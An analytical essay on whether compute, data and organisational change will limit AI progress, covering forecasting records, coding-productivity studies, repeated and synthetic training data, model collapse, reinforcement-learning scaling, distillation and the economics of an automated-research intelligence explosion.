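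The finding has its own weaknesses. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation to 2023 covers a huge range. The total is sensitive to small errors in how fast each network improves with scale, although the two scale-dependent gains still made up most of it when the researchers varied the difference by 25% either way. They did not test better training data, which cut the compute needed to about a fifth in the Apple study of web text. Their analysis also stops at 2023, before developers began to train models to reason at length. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this change improved models as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have, though such models cost much more to run.

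Compute is still doubling or tripling each year, so methods that depend on scale should keep producing gains through 2028. The finding matters more if the supply of chips stalls, because methods might then improve more slowly than before.

### Whether past success predicts more of it

People who predicted that progress would slow have a poor record. Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, since what they promised within six months took six to 18 months.

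| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, as measured by METR | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

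The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

These results are evidence against predictions that a shortage would have stopped progress by now. They are much weaker evidence against a limit that might arrive in 2028 or 2029, because someone who expects chips to run short in 2029 also expects fast progress in 2026. Developers also got past earlier shortages partly by spending more and buying a larger share of the world's chips, and they can't increase that share forever.

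The forecasts also aren't independent tests. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether it would stay fast or return to the older trend. Many of his forecasts were about halfway between the two, so one mistake about the trend can make a dozen forecasts too low. His results also don't show how much of the faster trend came from better methods and how much from more compute.

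Still, his comparison is a good reason not to expect a slowdown just because someone can name a shortage. To be useful, a prediction of a slowdown has to explain why the usual remedies, such as spending more or changing the method, will fail this time.

The forecasts of AI's economic effects were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by late 2026, and there was none.

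### The argument from organisational change

That combination of rapid progress in models and little change in the economy fits what Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society more than progress in capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that compares AI with electricity and the internet.

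Medicine is one of their examples. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to protect patients. Suppose a drug takes two years to design and eight to test (the numbers are invented). If AI made design ten times faster, the whole process would take 8.2 years instead of ten. Halving the length of the trials instead would cut it to six. Testing is the main constraint here, so a stronger model that only designs drugs would not shorten the process much.

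Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such delays as fixed. They criticise people who point to clinical trials and end the discussion there, and they want researchers to ask how testing could become faster. They also criticise those who assume that superintelligence will remove every obstacle.

Their position is compatible with the view that better methods keep getting around shortages. A laboratory could train a far stronger model every year while hospitals took a decade to use the first one well. More chips might then bring the next model sooner without speeding up new treatments.

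### What happened to programmers' output

Programmers adopted AI early, and their work leaves detailed records. They save each set of changes as a commit, submit finished work as a pull request for a colleague to review, and publish new versions of the program as releases.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared their output 21 to 30 weeks later. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, while a coding agent can write and edit whole files under the programmer's supervision.

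| Increase in | Autocomplete | Supervised coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Together, all the tools, including agents that work unsupervised, increased commits by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. Developers may have adopted the tools just as they became busier, which would exaggerate the gains. To check for this, the researchers looked at people who bought a GitHub subscription without AI features, and found that their extra activity soon disappeared.

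To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of what the previous stage delivers and the human work of checking and assembling it. They fitted the model to the autocomplete results and got an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human work. If the output of one stage rises by a factor of A, the output of the next rises by a factor of:

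G = (0.75 × A^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

When A is very large, the first term vanishes and G approaches 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59. Even unlimited code would therefore raise the output of the next stage by only 59%. Applying the formula through all five steps from lines of code to releases gives an increase of about 9%. The researchers acknowledge that the model is highly simplified, but it shows how a huge gain at one stage can almost disappear by the last.

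More releases don't guarantee more use. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how the human stages of work became overloaded at one software company. In June 2025 its technology chief told the engineers to use AI to double their pull requests within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 by April 2026. The researchers could firmly link only about a 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI, because the rest of the rise happened for everyone at the same time.

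The number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company turned to automated review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that developers later had to undo did not rise, but that measure misses problems that appear slowly, such as code that nobody understands well enough to maintain.

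Automated review may not solve the problem elsewhere. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of software developers, found no support for the idea that using AI for review removes the difficulty of reviewing so much AI-written code. Interviews suggested that reviewers turn to AI when they are overloaded, which would hide some of its benefit.

### Whether better models would remove the delay

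Human work may hold up AI only as long as models need people to check and finish their output. A model that could reliably review code, test it and decide what to release would remove the stages that now slow software releases. This is the most serious objection to the argument from organisational change, and the GitHub results give it some support. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, about twice what the study's model would predict if agents helped only with writing code. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents also help at later stages and that the gap between code and releases may narrow.

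The two studies disagree about what drives the gains. Among early users of Anthropic's Claude Code, Demirer and colleagues found that the gain in commits grew sharply after a stronger model, Opus 4.5, came out. A study by He and colleagues found that output grew as developers used AI more, and that the gap between AI users and non-users did not widen after any new model. But their test was weak, because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, and the comparison could not detect a benefit that reached everyone at once. Better models probably help, even at companies that don't reorganise.

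But access to a good model was not enough. At the company He and colleagues studied, everyone could use the same tools without a spending limit. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Some of that difference may arise because productive people use the tools more. Gains were also large in newer projects and small in older ones, where the researchers could not rule out zero gain.

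Some apparent resistance to change may be a response to weaknesses in the models. Kapoor and colleagues themselves see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. If a company won't give an agent open-ended work because the agent does it badly, better training data or better control would speed up adoption more than a reorganisation would.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, argues that superintelligent AI would bring changes far beyond those of an ordinary technology. That is more plausible for work done entirely on computers than for medicine or construction. However capable a model is, doctors must wait to see whether patients recover, and a regulator must accept the result. Even in software, an unusually favourable case, a company with unlimited AI budgets and strong pressure from its leaders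 took ten months to double its output.

Slow adoption could eventually hold back training too, because customers' spending helps pay for the chips. That had not happened by 2026. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue grew faster than superforecasters expected, even though the wider economy had barely changed.

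## Can computing power and data replace each other?

Data and computing power are separate limits only if neither can make up for a lack of the other. If developers could always turn extra chips into useful training data, a shortage of data would really be a shortage of chips. Developers can get more out of the same data by making a model larger, but the Chinchilla formula implies that this works only up to a point. They can also train on the same text repeatedly, have models write new text, or let a model learn from its own attempts at a task.

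### Training on the same text again

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) reports results from about 400 models trained on different amounts of fresh and repeated text. One model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained on the same 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

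They fitted a formula for how much fresh text the repeated text is worth:

effective tokens = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

Training a model on the same text four times is worth about as much as training it once on 3.7 times as much unique text. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times as much, and even an unlimited number of passes would be worth only 16 times as much.

In practice, a model can get worse long before that. After too many passes, it memorises its training text and predicts new text less well, which is called overfitting. Stanford researchers looked for ways around this in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), using only 200 million tokens of web text but with no limit on compute. With ordinary settings, both extra passes and extra parameters eventually made the models worse.

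One remedy was much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorising by shrinking the parameters slightly at every training step. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. Loss then kept falling as models got bigger, and the researchers estimated that an infinitely large model would reach 3.43. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models worked better, and three models with 300 million parameters each were enough to get below 3.43.

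Kim and colleagues estimate that this approach would need 5.17 times less data than ordinary training with repeats if both the size and the number of the models could grow forever. That saving is modest for unlimited computing power, because the largest training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year and it would cover just under two years of that growth. The estimate is also extrapolated from very small experiments, although the researchers predict that the saving would persist with more text.

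The best number of passes also depends on the size of the model. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured how much fresh text would have given the same loss as each run on repeated text. On the second pass, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. Repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, after four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. When they fixed the supply at a billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion. A developer with a fixed stock of text therefore can't keep increasing both the model's size and the number of passes. Chai and Xiong predict that, beyond a certain point, any extra compute would make the model worse.

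Some of that limit comes from settings developers chose for text they planned to use only once. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) reduced the batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. A model with 1.5 billion parameters then kept improving for 20 passes over a billion tokens, instead of eight. Packing the documents into new sequences on every pass, along with changes to how the model stores words, raised this to 32 passes.

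But small batches require many more adjustments to the model, which have to happen one after another, so adding chips does little to speed up training. Min estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters would need more than 20 years to learn nearly everything it could from 10 trillion tokens. Frontier training runs have lasted about two months, so time would limit a run of that scale long before the supply of chips did.

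### Having a model rewrite text

A developer can have a model rewrite a web page as an encyclopedia article or as questions and answers, instead of repeating the original page in the training data. The new version contains much the same information in different words, so the model in training has to learn more than the original wording.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters to compare ordinary web text with text rewritten by a language model. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rewritten text by itself was no faster. The best share of rewritten text was around 30%, and using a generator with more than about 8 billion parameters did not reliably help. However,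 the web text was unfiltered, so good filtering might have produced some of the same gain.

Gains are smaller when the comparison is with a carefully tuned model. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford group reused its 200 million tokens from 164,000 documents. It had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite every document up to 32 times and trained a model with 300 million parameters on the results. The loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41, as much as 1.48 times as much real text would have lowered it. By 32 rewrites, the gain had almost levelled off. The equivalent amount of real text rose to 1.64 times when the group joined all the versions of a document into one long text, and to 1.80 times when it inserted explanations of how each part of the original followed from the previous part.

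In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) report a much larger gain. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model as a rewriter, rewarding it for good writing, faithfulness to the source, and usefulness to the model being trained on its text. Whenever the model being trained stopped improving, they updated the rewriter to focus on what that model had not yet learned. Rewriting made the source text worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as simple repetition did. Models with 1.1 and 2 billion parameters trained this way outperformed ones trained on the same amount of fresh web text.

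The two results are hard to compare because Yu and Xiong measured accuracy on nine tests, while the Stanford group measured how well the model predicted ordinary web text. Some of the rewriting turned documents into questions and answers, which may help more on tests than in general. Together, the experiments suggest that rewriting can increase a collection's effective size by a factor of about 1.5 to 5.

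Developers already do this on a large scale. The synthetic collection in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) has 486 billion tokens, and the K2-Horizon models trained on about 10 trillion. But a faithful rewrite can't teach a skill that isn't in the original. If the rewriter adds something from its own training, the developer is using another model's data as well as compute. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about 75,000 times as many as the Stanford group used for its student models. The group argues that its gains don't come only from the rewriter's earlier training, but it did not test a rewriter trained only on the same small collection.

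### Whether model-written text makes models worse

In 2024, many people worried that training on model-written text would ruin later models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity (roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better) rose from 20 to 28. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance declined only slightly.

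When models learn from text written by earlier models, they lose rare things first. Suppose a word makes up one in a million tokens, and each model learns only from a million tokens written by the one before. The word has about a 37% chance of not appearing in a given sample. Once it has disappeared, later models cannot learn it. Over many rounds, the text becomes less varied.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that nobody throws away all the old data each time they train a model. They trained series of small models on simple children's stories. Loss rose each round when new text replaced the old, but stayed the same or fell when they added the new text to the old. They also proved for linear regression that the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each round replaces the data. If the data accumulates, round n adds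 only 1/n² of the first round's error, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times that error.

*From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows that even when models avoid collapse, accumulating data can't by itself make them better from round to round. To improve, they need new information.

In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (November 2026), Turgeman and Tirer considered the harder case in which a developer can't tell real data from synthetic data. Their simple statistical model estimates the mean and spread of a bell curve from a growing pool of data. The estimates eventually approach the true values if a fixed share of each new batch is real, however small. But learning slows down once more than half of each batch is synthetic. With equal batches that are 90% synthetic, the squared error in the mean falls in proportion to t^(−0.2), where t is the number of rounds,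 so halving the error takes 32 times as many rounds. With less than half synthetic data, it takes only about twice as many.

Another analysis, *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), argues that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. Both papers are theoretical, and neither gives a safe ratio of human to synthetic data for a frontier model.

Experiments on real language models mostly support cautiously mixing in model-written text. Kang and colleagues found no decline from rewritten text, but mixtures that included textbooks written from scratch by a model showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. They tested only one round of training, so the effect of many rounds remains unknown. A developer that keeps its old collections and adds rewritten text to them probably faces little risk of collapse before the end of 2028. The more practical concern is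 that the extra text will stop improving its models.

### Generating problems and keeping the good answers

Text written by models lacks new information, but programs that check answers can supply it, as they already do for mathematics problems that models write. This works because, as Transformer notes, checking an answer is often easier than finding it.

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small image generator on 500 real images of handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. When a verifier discarded bad images, the generated digits became about as clear as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images, but without a verifier they became much worse.

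However, Yi and colleagues proved, for linear regression, that repeated retraining pulls a model towards the verifier's own estimates. If the verifier is slightly wrong, the early gains level off and may reverse. A program that checks formal proofs avoids this problem because it doesn't share a model's errors. A second model that judges essays probably has some errors of its own, and the first model will learn them.

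Many coding problems fall between the two. *QueST* (2025) generated difficult programming problems but had no reliable solutions to them. It therefore had a model solve each problem several times, took the most common output as the right answer, and discarded tests on which more than half of the solutions failed to run. Training on the problems helped, but a majority vote gives the wrong answer when the model makes the same mistake most of the time.

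### How far a model can learn from its own attempts

Reinforcement learning needs relatively few problems, because the model's own attempts supply most of the training data and developers can reuse the problems. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that performance in mathematics depended mainly on the total amount of training and much less on the number of different problems, as long as the reuse was moderate.

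But practice on a fixed set of problems has a ceiling. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how RL improves with compute. In most experiments, a model with 8 billion parameters practised repeatedly on about 53,000 mathematics problems. Its success rate on problems held back for testing followed an S-shaped curve:

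success rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before training, C is the compute used, A is the ceiling, M is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B is how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, a run gets 80% of the possible gain with four times M and 90% with nine times M. More compute brings the success rate closer to A but never past it.

The ceiling depends on the method. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and a larger model also had a higher ceiling. Khatri and colleagues show that running longer isn't enough once progress levels off, so a developer may then need a better method, a larger model or new problems.

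More attempts at each problem help up to a point. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 16 attempts have about a 15% chance of including a solution, and 512 attempts have more than a 99% chance. If the model solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts, all 512 attempts will almost always fail.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied how to divide a fixed number of attempts among problems, attempts per problem and rounds of training. As the total grew, the best number of attempts per problem rose and then levelled off. In one set of experiments it levelled off at 512, although the researchers tried up to 2,048. They argue that such a limit is to be expected when the starting model and the set of problems stay the same. Extra compute then needs new problems, much as a larger model needs more text.

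### How better data saves compute

Conversely, improving the data with good filters saves compute, as the Apple study showed. Min cites a result by Fang and colleagues that, with the same compute and suitable settings, training repeatedly on filtered text can beat training on a collection ten times larger that includes the discarded text.

Adding a different kind of data can help too. Muennighoff and colleagues mixed computer code into English text and found that this could double the effective amount of data, even on tests that involved no code.

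A larger saving comes from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The weaker model can copy good answers instead of finding them by trial and error. In the 2025 Stanford study, Kim and colleagues distilled a group of eight models into a single model of 300 million parameters, which kept 83% of the group's advantage and needed an eighth as much computing power to run. Its loss was also lower than they had predicted for an infinitely large model trained on its own.

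Distillation is cheap because another developer has already paid to train the model that supplies the answers. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations. Writing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so writing 10 billion tokens of answers takes about 2 × 10^21 operations, less than a four-thousandth as many. At $15 per million tokens, the price of Grok 4, a competitor could buy those answers for $150,000. Transformer reports that smaller companies can effectively multiply their computing power severalfold this way.

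Distillation became a political dispute in 2026. Anthropic alleged that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had distilled its models illicitly. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026).

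Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) explains that distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but that OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in talks in July as a standard technique. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

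The second view is more plausible. A company still needs a capable base model, its own training methods and enough chips to use the answers it collects. Each side also has an interest in its own version, since the accusation supports tighter controls and the denial protects the reputation of Chinese engineers. Even if distillation explains much of the catching up, that doesn't show that data can replace compute at the frontier, because the leading laboratory has no stronger model to copy except one it has trained itself.

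### Dividing a budget between generating data and training on it

Generating data uses compute that could have gone to training. The amount depends on the size of the generator and on how much of its output the developer keeps. Training on a token takes about six operations per parameter, three times as many as generating one. In the 2026 Stanford experiment, the generator was so much larger than the student that generating a token took about nine times as much compute as training on it. With the same generator and a student of 100 billion parameters, generating a token would take less than 3% as much compute as training on it.

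Generating new text can take more compute than training on it if most of the text fails a check. Suppose a developer has a trillion tokens of good mathematical text and enough compute, 2.4 × 10^25 operations, to train a model with 100 billion parameters on that text 40 times. The developer could use some of the compute to write new solutions with a model of the same size. If only one solution in 30 passes the check, generating each token the developer keeps takes ten times as much compute as training on it once.

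The table applies Muennighoff and colleagues' formula to the real and new text together. The calculation assumes that checked solutions are as useful as human ones and leaves out the resources needed for checking.

| Share of compute for generating | New tokens kept | Passes over all the text | Worth in fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40 | 14.9 trillion |
| 12.5% | 0.5 trillion | 23 | 18.9 trillion |
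| 25% | 1 trillion | 15 | 20.2 trillion |
| 50% | 2 trillion | 6.7 | 17.2 trillion |
| 75% | 3 trillion | 2.5 | 9.7 trillion |

Using about a quarter of the compute to generate new data works best here, making the training set worth about a third more than repeating the existing data alone would. Using three-quarters is worse than generating no data, because too little compute remains for training.

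The best share of compute for generation depends heavily on how fast repeated text loses its value. If it lost value three times as fast, the best share would be nearly half. If the developer could keep every solution, generating a token would take only a third as much compute as training on it, and the best plan would be to write about 10 trillion new tokens with 8% of the compute. In theory, the result would be worth about 35 trillion fresh tokens. But that assumes the ten-trillionth generated token is still as useful as a human-written one, and the Stanford group's rewrites had almost stopped helping after 32 versions.

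### Which tasks allow the exchange

Turning compute into data works best in formal mathematics, because the proof checker stays reliable as the model improves. It works almost as well for programming contests and well-tested code. In these fields, more compute can mostly make up for a shortage of data, although someone still has to find problems of the right difficulty.

For general knowledge and ordinary text, computing power can only partly replace data. Repeating and rewriting text can make a collection as useful as one several times larger, which may keep the quantity of text from becoming the main limit before the end of 2028. But neither method can supply facts that nobody wrote down. Developers also can't multiply the gains from the two methods together, because both draw on the same information.

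Replacing data with computing power is even harder for expert work. Forethought describes a "human-quality ceiling", roughly the best data that developers can get from human experts and their work. Companies can pay for missing examples up to that level, as OpenAI reportedly did when it hired former investment bankers to build financial models. To go beyond it, AI systems would have to use scarce compute to produce better examples than any that exist. Davidson expects this to slow progress but not stop it, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it.

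That reasoning doesn't help where nobody can easily check the answer. Transformer describes a catch-22 in which current models can't simulate messy real situations well, and won't be able to until they have data from those situations. A developer could generate a million negotiations between two companies, but one model would be playing both sides and another would be judging the result. If both models are wrong about how real buyers behave, more compute would only reinforce the same mistake.

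## Would automated AI research be held back by a fixed supply of chips?

AI systems already do part of the work of improving AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with only broad human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. They estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

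If AI research were automated, skilled labour would be plentiful, and AI might improve AI methods faster and faster without any more chips. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) bases its case for very fast progress on the growth of AI's total cognitive labour, which it puts at more than 500 times the growth of human cognitive labour. But extra labour speeds up research only if a shortage of labour is what limits it, and researchers also need chips to test their ideas. The stock of chips grows every year, but a new factory takes years to build, while a better training method can go into use almost at once. Most studies therefore examine what would happen if the stock stayed fixed.

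### The elasticity of substitution

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. Here, it is the percentage by which a laboratory minimizing its costs would increase its compute per researcher if wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute. If the elasticity is zero, the laboratory needs compute and researchers in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers. Inputs are called complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

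The usual formula, with equal weights for both inputs, is:

output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ = 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of the product of compute and labour. If compute stays fixed at one unit while labour rises from one unit to 100, an elasticity of 0.5 gives an output of 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 2. The table gives the results for other values.

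| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the labour | With 100,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 316 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 30 | 25,000 | No ceiling |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and chips is below 1, a fixed supply of chips limits research output, however many researchers are added. More chips would raise that limit, so progress would depend on chip production but would not have to stop. If the stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year and labour was plentiful, for example, research output could also grow 2.5-fold a year.

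### Estimates from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this elasticity for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They compared each company's research compute per employee with its wages relative to the price of renting chips.

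Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories increased their compute per employee by an even larger factor. This gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. At that value, a tenfold fall in the relative price of compute would lead a laboratory to use about 380 times as much of it per researcher.

In the other model, researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training run. A laboratory with ten units of research compute, whose largest run takes one unit, can run ten full-size experiments. If both amounts grow 100-fold, it can still run only ten. Because training runs grew so fast, the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages, even though chips got cheaper. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on compute. If they could easily have used more labour instead, they would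 have cut back on compute, so this version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about how much can be learned from small experiments. Clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips if small experiments reliably show what will work in a large model, but not if ideas have to be tested near full size.

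### When progress would become explosive

Whitfill and Wu also worked out under what conditions progress would keep speeding up on a fixed stock of chips. In their model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at a rate proportional to A^φ × effort^λ. φ describes how past progress affects the next discovery, and λ is below 1 if parallel researchers duplicate one another's work. Better algorithms also let the same chips run more AI researchers, so the supply of labour grows with A.

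| Elasticity between labour and compute | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, where γ is the weight of compute |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

For example, if φ = 0.5, λ = 0.7 and γ = 0.5, an elasticity above 1 gives a sum of 1.2, and growth is explosive. An elasticity of exactly 1 gives 0.85, and growth fades. With an elasticity below 1, only φ counts, and 0.5 is far too low for explosive growth. Whitfill and Wu consider a φ above 1 fairly implausible, because even a constant number of human researchers would then produce an explosion. In their model, an elasticity below 1 therefore nearly rules out an explosion.

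### How good the data are

The study's weakest number is its estimate of research compute. Laboratories rarely publish this figure, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. They took the ratio from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. According to Epoch AI, reports on that year gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research figure was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Outsiders also don't know how OpenAI distinguished research from training.

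Later estimates are much higher. If everything except the final runs of released models counts as research, the shares that Denain and Wu calculated imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on research as on final training, Z.ai seven times as much and MiniMax three times as much. That definition is too broad, because it includes synthetic data and unreleased models. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently, so a dollar spent on them buys fewer operations. But a ratio of one to three still looks much too low.

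The method compares proportional changes, so a wrong ratio would do little harm if it stayed constant. But the ratio can change quickly. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Those figures extend beyond the period of the study, so they don't show how much the ratio changed during it.

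The assumption is a bigger problem for the model with full-size experiments. A constant ratio means that every laboratory could always run the same number of full-size experiments, so the data can't show what happens when that number changes. Training compute is also on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the model accounts for 98% of the variation.

The estimate of 2.58 isn't secure either. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They describe their checks as giving similar results, but an estimate below 1 means that labour and compute are complements rather than substitutes. The practical change is smaller than that suggests, because 0.89 isn't clearly different from 1 and, with equal weights, its ceiling would be around 300-fold. Still, the data don't establish that labour can replace chips.

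In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which Whitfill and Wu also worked on, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues call these estimates inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either. The survey would be cheap but hard to interpret. In the formula above, doubling labour raises output by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2. Few managers could tell those increases apart, although the difference becomes enormous once labour has grown 100,000-fold. An experiment with automated researchers, whose numbers a laboratory can raise 100-fold, would be much more informative.

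### Davidson's replies on compute

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson responds to the objection that chips would hold back automated research. Economists' estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in other industries range from about 0.45 to 0.87. If researchers and chips are given equal weight, these estimates imply that unlimited AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could make progress at most 2 to 100 times faster. The estimate for US manufacturing implies a limit of about 6 times.

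Davidson doubts that such estimates apply to AI research. They come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but automated researchers would become smarter and faster too. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers estimated how fast progress would be if every employee at a laboratory became as good as its best one. Their median answer was six times as fast.

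Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise to use whatever they have plenty of. Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. As algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can also run more experiments on models of a given ability.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that better algorithms don't increase their number. Davidson replies that training runs grew faster than the supply of chips over the past decade, so the world's chips could run fewer of these experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the objection, but weaker evidence against a milder one, because the leading laboratories also hired many more researchers and bought a larger share of the chips.

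Davidson concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1. The first table shows that the difference between those values matters little at first. With 100 times the labour, output rises to 6 times its original level if the elasticity is 0.83, and 10 times if it is 1. With 100,000 times the labour, it rises to 20 times and 316 times. If the elasticity is in this range, chips would start to hold back an explosion only in its later stages.

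That conclusion relies partly on his judgement that a ceiling below tenfold is implausible. He lists what abundant researchers could do, such as designing better experiments, stopping bad ones early and improving every part of the software. But the dispute is about how much these things would help.

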